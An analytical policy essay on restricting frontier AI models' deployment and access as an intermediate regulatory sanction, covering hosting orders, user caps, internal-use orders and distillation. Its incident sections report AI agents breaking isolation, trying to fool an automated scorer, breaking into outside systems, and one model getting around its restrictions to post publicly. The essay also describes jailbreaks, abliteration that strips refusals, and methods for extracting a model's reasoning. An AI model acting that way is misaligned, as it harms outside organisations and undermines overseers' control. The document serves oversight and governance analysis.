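# Narrowing deployment and access as an intermediate sanction on AI developers

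## What narrowing access means and how it differs from a halt

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them and sell access to the public. Governments have begun to set rules for the dangers these models pose, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The companies all use safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions. Sometimes the safeguards are too weak, and a regulator has to decide what to do about a model that people already use.

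A narrowing order is a binding restriction on how, to whom or how fast a developer offers a model, and it leaves some use running. It falls between a fine and a halt. A fine costs the company money but doesn't change the model, so people who misuse it can continue. A halt takes the model away from them and from everyone else, including firms that have built it into hospital software. A narrowing order can take four forms.

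- Hosted access only: a company may go on selling a chat service that runs on its own or a cloud provider's servers, but it may not publish the model's files for download.
- Withdrawal of fine-tuning, tools or single capabilities: a company has to switch off the feature that lets its coding assistant run commands on a customer's computer, while the assistant goes on answering questions.
- Limits on users: only security firms that have proved their identity may use the model, or anyone may, up to a million accounts.
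- Staged rollout: a new model goes to ten thousand customers in its first month and to a hundred thousand in its second, provided that the first month brought no serious misuse to light.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer. Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, publish their weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, nobody can undo publication. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take their copies down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy keeps it.

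Publishing a model's weights does not mean everyone can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release (whether a developer makes something available) from access (whether people have the hardware, money and skill to use it). They estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, or $200,000 excluding servers. By contrast, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer.

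Other developers keep the weights and offer hosted access, meaning the model runs on their own or a cloud provider's servers. Most people use such a model through an app, where they type and it answers. Programmers use an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. Large cloud companies sell access to the same models to their own customers, and thousands of firms build products on them, so a person may use a frontier model inside a homework helper or an office program without dealing with its developer. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an easy interface helps more people without technical training use a model, including some who are malicious.

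People can reach a model by many routes, as Anthropic's usage policy shows. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), the policy binds users of the company's chat app and coding tool, API customers, cloud platforms, authorised resellers and people who use products with a Claude model inside. Anthropic reserves the right to warn any of them, slow or cap their use, or cut them off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that, from 20 November 2026, an intermediary that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models needs the company's approval, while an app that only uses a model for its own features does not need approval for that use. This distinction matters to regulators too, because a limit on who may use a model does little if an intermediary can pass the access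 on.

Fine-tuning access lets customers train a hosted model further on their own data while the developer keeps the weights. Tool access lets the model act outside the conversation, for example by browsing, running code or using accounts. The safeguards run on the same servers as the model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Users sometimes find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards. Attackers succeed less often than they did, but still at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer of a hosted model can at least fix a vulnerability for every user at once.

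An order to narrow access works only if someone can carry it out. The developer or cloud provider can restrict access to a hosted model, but nobody can do so for weights already on thousands of private machines.

### Where narrowing ends and a halt begins

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications, which in some industries could cause loss of life or serious economic harm. The paper cites two early shutdowns. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Both shutdowns caused little disruption because few products depended on either system yet. Halting a model that has been on sale for a year would be more disruptive, so the longer a regulator waits, the more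 it needs a milder option.

One weakness of narrowing is that the danger continues wherever access remains. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company finds that attackers are getting past its filters and considers limiting the model to a short list of approved customers. It decides against this because the same attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Restricting access by type of user works only if the developer can keep the permitted users separate from everyone else.

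To narrow access without halting it, a developer must be able to tell permitted users from barred ones in time to comply. In June 2026 a US order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying. The order was narrower than a halt, but customers it did not cover lost access to the two models as well.

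### Sanction, precaution and the developer's own choice

Access to a model could be limited to a few dozen approved organisations for three quite different reasons, and the restriction would look the same from outside in each case.

Narrowing access may be a sanction for a failing. The regulator then has to show that the developer owed a duty and broke it, using evidence of past conduct such as logs, emails and missed deadlines. The developer should have a chance to contest that evidence. The restriction should be in proportion to the fault, and it ends when the developer has served a set term or put right what it did wrong.

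Narrowing access may be a precaution, which requires no failing by the developer. The regulator has to show that the model, as the company now offers it, carries a risk that the restriction would reduce. A test in which outsiders got past the safeguards would be evidence of such a risk, even if the developer had followed every rule. A precaution ends when the risk falls, which can happen without the developer doing anything. For example, equally capable tools may become freely available elsewhere, leaving very little marginal harm (the harm a model makes possible beyond what other available tools already allow).

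A developer may also narrow access by choice. *License To Model*, a law-firm commentary published by Mondaq, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies. In June it sold the public Fable 5, a version with extra guardrails. A company that restricts itself does not have to prove to outsiders that the restriction is necessary or that lifting it is safe.

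The line between voluntary and imposed restrictions is not always clear. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying CNBC, reports that OpenAI agreed to offer new models only to "trusted partners" in response to government requests, while a White House official insisted that all such cooperation was voluntary. Mondaq describes the government's voluntary review of new models as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A company that restricts access under this kind of pressure has no order to appeal, and its customers cannot tell who would decide to restore access.

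The June order, which the administration lifted within weeks, took a legal form, but its grounds were unclear. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern behind it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). In *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, Albergotti (2026) suggested it might be political retribution for the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and noted that if it was real policy, other labs would face the same restrictions. This offers a way to distinguish a precaution from a sanction, since a precaution against a weakness that many models share has to cover all of them, while a sanction covers only the developer at fault. When an order doesn't state its grounds, nobody can apply this test or tell when the order should end.

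A harder case is a model that looks safe but comes from a developer that has broken its reporting duties. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the duties that now exist in several places. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

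Suppose outside testers find nothing alarming in a model, but the regulator later learns that the developer failed to report two incidents. If the regulator narrows access as a sanction, it can easily prove the violation, because it only has to check the dates to show that the developer missed the reporting deadline. But customers lose a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, whereas a fine would have penalized the developer without affecting them.

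A breach by the developer adds no evidence that its model is dangerous, but it removes some of the evidence that the model is safe, because part of the model's good record came from the developer. A year without reported incidents is some evidence of safety if the company reports every incident, but very little if it hides some. This is enough to justify narrowing as a mild precaution, such as holding the number of users where it is until an outsider has reviewed the incident logs. If the logs confirm the good record, the restriction should be lifted, even if the developer is unrepentant. The fine for the breach is a separate matter.

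A stricter regulator could fairly object that a rich company will willingly pay fines to stay silent, so narrowing access may be justified as a sanction after repeated concealment. The order should then state how long it lasts or what conduct will end it, because no test of the model can show when a punishment should end. Under the EU Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which encourages companies to come forward. Narrowing access after every honest report would undo that encouragement, whereas narrowing it after concealment makes silence worse for the company than reporting.

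### Deployment corrections and the missing authority

The idea of a middle step began as something developers would do themselves. O'Brien, Ee and Williams wanted companies to be able to react quickly when a model already on sale proved dangerous. They borrowed from how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins and sorted the possible reactions, which they called "deployment corrections", into five categories.

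| Category | What it can include | Nearest narrowing order |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking particular people or groups; keeping access for an approved list | Limits on users |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on end users, on applications | Limits on users, in part |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Less text per request, no fine-tuning, output filters, less autonomy | Withdrawal of capabilities |
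| Use case restrictions | A ban on high-stakes applications; a specialised version of the model; no browsing or other tools | Withdrawal of tools, in part |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market, powering off, destruction, a ban on return until an independent review | None: this is a halt |

A company can combine these measures. In another of the paper's scenarios, a developer raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour, and users build automated agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it months later, after identifying the culprits. The paper also suggests moving most users back to an older model while the developer works on a fix, so that fewer of them lose service entirely.

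The table omits two of the four forms of narrowing order, hosted access and staged release. The paper treats hosted access as a precondition and describes the restrictions it proposes as largely unenforceable for open models. Staged release appears only as a filter before deployment. A regulator who copied the table would therefore have no order covering the publication of weights or the speed of a launch.

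The larger gap is that the developer itself watches for trouble, chooses the correction and decides when to lift it, if possible with outside help. This means a company that has just failed also judges how serious its failure was. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a company that restricts its own model risks damage to its reputation, lost revenue and claims from customers, and that a less careful competitor may pick up the business. They suggest that governments could require response plans and should be told of incidents. But they leave open who should have the authority to start a correction, and whether regulation could force developers to keep control of their models in the first place. A follow-up from the same group, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), describes the corrections as a spectrum and adds a need for thresholds and constant monitoring,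 but still leaves this work to the developer.

US banking law has had an outside authority for this purpose since 1991, when Congress adopted prompt corrective action after a wave of bank failures. As a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, falls, the restrictions on the bank tighten in steps. A bank that drops below the required level must submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, limit its growth, and stop taking brokered deposits, which come through intermediaries. If its capital falls further, supervisors can restrict its business more heavily and remove its managers, and a bank with almost no capital left normally goes into receivership within months. Until then the bank stays open and its depositors keep their accounts, but the supervisor, rather than the bank, decides what it may still do.

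## Which risks depend on outside access, and which do not

Bank supervisors can tie restrictions to a single number, because a bank that is short of capital is closer to failure whatever caused the shortage. AI regulators have no such number, because two models can fail the same safety test for different reasons, and a restriction that reduces the risk from one may not reduce the risk from the other. So a regulator has to work out how the harm would happen before choosing a restriction.

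Suppose a model can break into company networks. A criminal could subscribe and ask for its help, or a foreign intelligence service could steal its files. A customer's coding assistant could enter a system that its user never meant it to touch. The model could also break into a network during a test, before anyone has bought it. Cutting the number of subscribers might keep out the criminal, but it would not reduce the risk of theft or of a break-in during testing.

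### Five paths to harm

Most proposals focus on misuse by customers, in which someone with an account gets past the safeguards and uses the model to help carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

Theft or release of weights puts a copy beyond the developer's control, and whoever holds it can train away the model's refusals. Thieves target the company's computers and staff, so the defences against theft are also internal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

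A model can take harmful actions while serving customers even when no one intends harm. For example, a user might ask an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task, to tidy a database, and the agent might delete the wrong database. The risk grows with how much the model does without supervision.

Harm to ordinary users falls on the account holders themselves, for example when a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice or feeds a delusion.

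Finally, harm can arise inside the developer, during training, testing or internal deployment. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, piloted an assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in-house. The Decoder reported that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies.

### A simple model of misuse

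Misuse is the easiest path to put into figures:

*expected harm = users × share who attempt misuse × chance of getting past safeguards × marginal harm per success*

In a hypothetical case, a model has 10 million users, 1 in 100,000 of them attempts something seriously harmful, and each of those people has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards. On average, 2 of the 100 people who try will succeed. If each success does $3 million more damage than the person could have done with other tools, the expected additional harm is $6 million.

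Restrictions reduce the expected harm from misuse in different ways. Limits on users reduce the number of people who could attempt misuse, and vetting also aims to reduce the share who do. Hosted access lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds because the developer's filters stay in place. Withdrawing a capability, such as running code, mostly reduces the marginal harm because a criminal gets less help from the model. Withdrawing fine-tuning also reduces the chance of success, because customers can use it to weaken a model's refusals. A staged rollout temporarily limits the number of users, and it helps most if the developer uses that time to make the safeguards harder to beat.

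| Invented scenario | People who attempt misuse | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, 10 million users | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Cap of 1 million users, which shuts out misusers in proportion | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Same cap, but half of the misusers get in anyway | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| No cap, but better classifiers | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Published weights, with the safeguards mostly stripped out | 100 | 90% | 90 |

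The table leaves out marginal harm, meaning the harm that outside access adds to what would happen without it, which can matter more than everything the table includes. If marginal harm is close to zero, shutting out nine million users prevents almost no harm.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The formula treats its factors as independent, which is often wrong, partly because the people a cap shuts out are not average users. A cap turns away people who arrive late, and a determined attacker can get around it by signing up early, buying someone else's account or stealing a key. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its API keys and used up a substantial amount of credit. The key worked only on public models, so the thieves gained no access they couldn't have bought. If it had worked on a restricted model, a limit on the number of users would not have revealed the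 theft.

People also try more than once. If 2% is the chance per attempt, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The base case would then produce about 64 successes instead of 2. In practice, attempts are not independent, because jailbreaks spread. Suppose each year has a 2% chance that someone publishes a working jailbreak and all 100 misusers copy it. The average is still 2 successes a year, but 49 years in 50 have none and the other has 100, so a regulator could learn very little from a year without any.

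Two more of the factors are related, because the people most skilled at getting past a filter are often the ones who can do the most damage afterwards.

Narrower access can also come with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's cyber testers and some of its early-access partners work with reduced safeguards, and partners who use Mythos 5 have no cyber safeguards. There are good reasons for this, since a security firm can't study attacks with a model that refuses to discuss them, but weaker safeguards can offset part of the reduction in risk. If an order cuts the base case from 10 million users to 10,000 and the safeguards then stop nobody, the expected number of successes falls from 2 to 0.1, a twentyfold reduction rather than the thousandfold one that the drop in users alone would suggest.

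User counts can leave out people who have access to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people employed through outside vendors chatted with Anthropic's models to help improve them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon classifiers did not run on these chats because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

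The gap may well have done no harm, but it shows how much a small group can add to the total. At the base case's invented rates, an average of 0.5 of the 50,000 contractors would attempt misuse. If no safeguard stops them, the contractors add 0.5 expected successes to the customers' 2, although they make up only half a percent of the people with access. The Next Web reports that, in a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release.

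### The four restrictions against the five paths

The formula covers misuse only. Some of the same restrictions work better or worse on the other paths, and for different reasons.

| Path | Hosted access only | Withdrawal of fine-tuning, tools or capabilities | Limits on users | Staged rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Helps: the developer's filters stay in front of the model | Helps: a successful misuser gets less from the model | Helps in part: determined misusers find other ways in | Helps for a time: fewer misusers have access while the developer fixes weaknesses |
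| Theft or release of weights | Prevents release but not theft: the developer still holds the files | Does little: a thief can add the tools back | Does little: a thief attacks servers and staff | Does little: the files exist before the first customer does |
| Harmful actions by the model while serving customers | Helps in part: the developer can watch sessions and stop them | Helps most: a model without tools cannot act outside the conversation | Helps roughly in proportion: fewer sessions mean fewer accidents | Helps: faults come to light while few systems are exposed |
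| Harm to ordinary users | Helps a little: the developer can correct the model for everyone at once | Helps only if the withdrawn feature causes the harm | Protects the people it shuts out and nobody else | Helps with harms that show quickly, because slow ones outlast the early stages |
| Harm inside the developer | Does nothing: the model already runs on the developer's servers | Does nothing unless the order also covers the developer's own use | Does nothing: staff and test systems are not customers | Does nothing: training and testing come before the first stage |

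Limits on users are better suited to preventing accidents than misuse, because someone planning misuse has a stronger reason to evade them than an ordinary customer does. Cutting the number of customers by 90% should cut accidents by a similar proportion, provided the remaining customers don't use the model more heavily or for riskier work.

The bottom row of the table is empty because all four restrictions apply only when a developer offers its model to someone else. In 2026, two developers reported serious harm that occurred before they had done so.

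### The test incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the hosting site Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

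Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood scientist, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

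Capping OpenAI's customers, even at zero, would have left all of those agents running. Customers were using better-protected systems. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. It found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though it had improved its monitoring methods with hindsight of this incident. Both results are OpenAI's own, and the outside investigators had agreed not to assess the safeguards.

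OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had supplied the environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

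In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment with a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It had by then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September it also attributed them to the models interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to their willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack.

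Under either explanation, the harm did not come from customer access, and limiting Mythos 5 to approved organisations would not have prevented it, because Anthropic's testing partner would still have had the model. A narrowing order could make such incidents more likely. If a regulator allows wider release only after more cyber tests, the developer will run more of them, with the customer safeguards switched off each time. This is not a reason to drop the tests, but a regulator who requires them should also set conditions for how the developer runs them.

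### Measuring risk before release

The misuse formula can't describe these incidents, since the number of customers is its first factor and none were involved. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a different product for models that developers use internally:

*compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. Reach is the share of other systems and users the model could affect if it misbehaved. A powerful model in a sealed test environment has a reach near zero, so it scores as almost harmless. Mehta considers this dangerous and sets a minimum reach for any model above a certain capability.

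The July attack shows why that minimum matters. Suppose a developer rates a sealed model's reach at 0.01, but the seal fails and the true figure is 0.2. The risk was twenty times what the developer had calculated, though neither the model nor its customers had changed. The formula gives only a rough estimate, and nobody has calibrated it against real incidents. It helps a regulator by pointing to different controls: network isolation, limits on tools, caps on how fast a deployment grows, and regular audits.

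Mehta argues that internal deployments deserve attention first because they often come before public ones and involve the most capable versions of a model. They are also among the least regulated, since the EU AI Act and other formal regulations largely exclude purely internal tools that a developer never intends to sell.

### Writing an order that covers internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example of narrowing internal deployment. OpenAI had given a limited group of staff access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it got around its restrictions and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused internal access after this and similar incidents.

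The company then built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It added a monitor that can pause the work and alert the user. The monitor follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. The company also gave staff better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

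Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored access to a limited group and by 20 July, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

This is close to what a regulator might want to order, but OpenAI made every decision itself, including which situations to replay, how serious the misses were and when staff could use the model again. Users can also carry on after a warning from the monitor if it seems to be a false alarm. A regulator would need an outsider to choose the situations and judge the misses, and a rule on who may override the monitor.

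The order would also need a broader scope than an order about customers. It can't identify models by product name, since the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had none, so it has to use a capability threshold. OpenAI adopted one for itself after the attack, and now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluations.

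The order also has to name the activities it covers: training, evaluation, staff use, and work by contractors and outside testers. Before the attack, OpenAI was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not extend that monitoring to the evaluations that went wrong. An order covering only "use by employees" would have left the same gap. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to state what is out of bounds, and to have a monitor that can end the run.

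A regulator could draft the central clause roughly like this: *Until the regulator accepts the results of an independent replay test, the developer may run any model at or above the stated capability with tools only if it has verified the environment's isolation before the run and a monitor able to stop the run is in place. This applies to training, evaluation and internal use.* A second clause would set a time limit for people to act. OpenAI's rule for the most severe alerts is that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

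A monitor needs to track a model's actions as well as its written reasoning. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the summer's incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they relied on the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. The classifiers that Anthropic runs on the public Fable 5 would have blocked the model's actions.

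Requiring those same customer classifiers in every test would defeat the purpose of tests meant to find out what a model can do when its safeguards fail. It makes more sense to let the developer switch off the filters that refuse dangerous requests and require it to keep the measures that contain the model. Adding those measures takes time. Anthropic paused its external cyber tests and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments while it put such measures in place, and some of those environments were still closed at the end of August. In October, after finding more unintended contact with outside websites, it cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards worked, as ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports.

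Customers can notice when a developer ignores a restriction on its public service, but hardly anyone outside the company can see internal use, so the order must require logs and prompt reporting. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar noted that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident did not come to light until August. Someone independent must also be able to read the logs. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes one possible arrangement, in which METR's researchers can use Anthropic's internal systems as employees do. A regulator could make such access a condition of the order, so that the developer could not withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

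## Limiting a model to hosted access

A hosting order forbids a developer to release a model's weights, whether by posting them for download or by giving copies to selected customers. The developer can therefore still act if something goes wrong after the model goes on sale.

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use a model through controlled interactions instead of giving them the software. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with six steps: fully closed, gradual release, use through a hosted website, use through an API, downloadable, and fully open. A hosting order rules out the last two and lets the developer choose among the others.

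### What the developer can still do

The developer of a hosted model can see what its customers do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher outside the US who used Claude models to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher connected through rented US servers to get around Anthropic's regional limits and exchanged thousands of messages with the models over several weeks. Because classifiers blocked high-risk biology on the stronger models, the researcher did all of this with the weakest class, and Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help. If the researcher had downloaded a model instead, no classifier would have blocked high-risk biology and no company would have had the messages.

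A developer that hosts its model can also close accounts, strengthen safeguards quickly, and withdraw the model or later restore it. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models after the US government barred foreign users from them. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing* reports that customers regained access to Fable a day after the government lifted its restrictions.

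A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over access to it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require that control. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which may be weak even before anyone edits the weights. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

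The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers then altered the model by "abliteration", a way of editing a model to suppress its refusals. The altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal work.

A hosting order therefore almost completely prevents copies of the model from spreading where the developer cannot recall them, and outsiders from stripping out its safeguards. People can still misuse the model through the interface. Anthropic reports that a group of hackers it links to the extortion collective ShinyHunters stole an API key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Hosting gave the company a way to cut such people off, but only after they had done some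 damage.

Someone could also still steal the weights and would then have everything a download would have provided. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep its copy to itself, so fewer people would have the model than if the weights were published, but the developer might never learn that the copy exists.

### Distillation

A rival can also copy much of what a hosted model does without access to its weights by using distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The same method works on a competitor's model if someone can collect enough answers.

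In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In its September report, Anthropic extended the accusation to seven developers based in China and gave counts for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
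|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day run |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. Part of the increase may come from Anthropic getting better at finding them. Anthropic made the counts itself, and it competes with every developer in the table. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA also named six Chinese companies, accusing them of systematically mining American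 models since 2024, including those of OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Alibaba's operators got Claude to include its reasoning in the visible answer by adding the same instruction to every request. They saved these answers and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen models. At the peak, they sent nearly 3 million requests a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

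Anthropic had tried to prevent this by replacing the raw reasoning with a coded reference that its servers could look up later. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 it has stopped new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning. Developers trying to extract the reasoning have kept finding new methods, and one developer tested more than 12,000 differently worded requests to see which would work.

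During Zhipu's campaign, its staff tried to extract the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the answers. They then moved to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. A regulator that orders one developer to tighten its safeguards may therefore push such attempts to its competitors.

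Distillation weakens a hosting order because others can copy a model's capabilities by training on its outputs, without obtaining its weights. The distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that it can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges barely cover those subjects. It's hard to tell how much of any Chinese model's strength comes from Claude, since Chinese developers also do capable research of their own. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the US can stop distillation at all.

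If a hosting order names only the large model, the developer can also use distillation, training a small model on the large one's outputs and publishing that. The order therefore has to cover models trained on the restricted model's outputs, at least above some level of capability.

### Why the order costs some firms and not others

The same hosting order can affect two developers differently. Suppose both conceal the same kind of incident, and the regulator orders each to offer its next model only through hosted access. A developer that has never published weights loses only the option to publish later. One that planned to publish loses the customers that run the model on their own machines and the competing cloud firms that sell it, though it can still earn money from its own hosted service, as Zhipu does.

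A hosted-access order therefore punishes a developer's choice of business model more than its fault. To penalize a closed developer equally, the regulator has to use a different sanction, such as a fine or the loss of a feature.

An order limiting a model to hosted access burdens an open-weight developer more than a closed one, which already takes that precaution. The unequal burden is easier to defend if the order is meant as a precaution, because only the open-weight developer's mistakes would be permanent.

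Even so, closed developers gain when a regulator restricts an open-weight competitor, and they supply much of the evidence. Anthropic ran the tests of GLM-5.3 described above and drew public attention to the model's dangers. The results may well be right, but a regulator should have someone else repeat the tests before relying on them. In the US, however, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk and so far leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

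Timing matters more for this restriction than for any other because an order can stop only future releases. Versions already published stay in use whatever the developer does.

### The case for open weights

AISI, which has no model to sell, lists several benefits of publishing weights. Users can adapt a model to their own work and run it privately, without sending data to the developer. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs the weights. Users also get a model that nobody else can change or discontinue. A hospital running its own copy of an open model would have kept it in June 2026, while Anthropic's customers waited to regain access to theirs. Criminals who have a copy are protected from interruption in the same way.

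Open models also keep prices down, partly because any cloud company can offer them. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which did worse on the test than the others. Under a hosting order, the developer could still keep its price low, but no other company could offer the same model for less.

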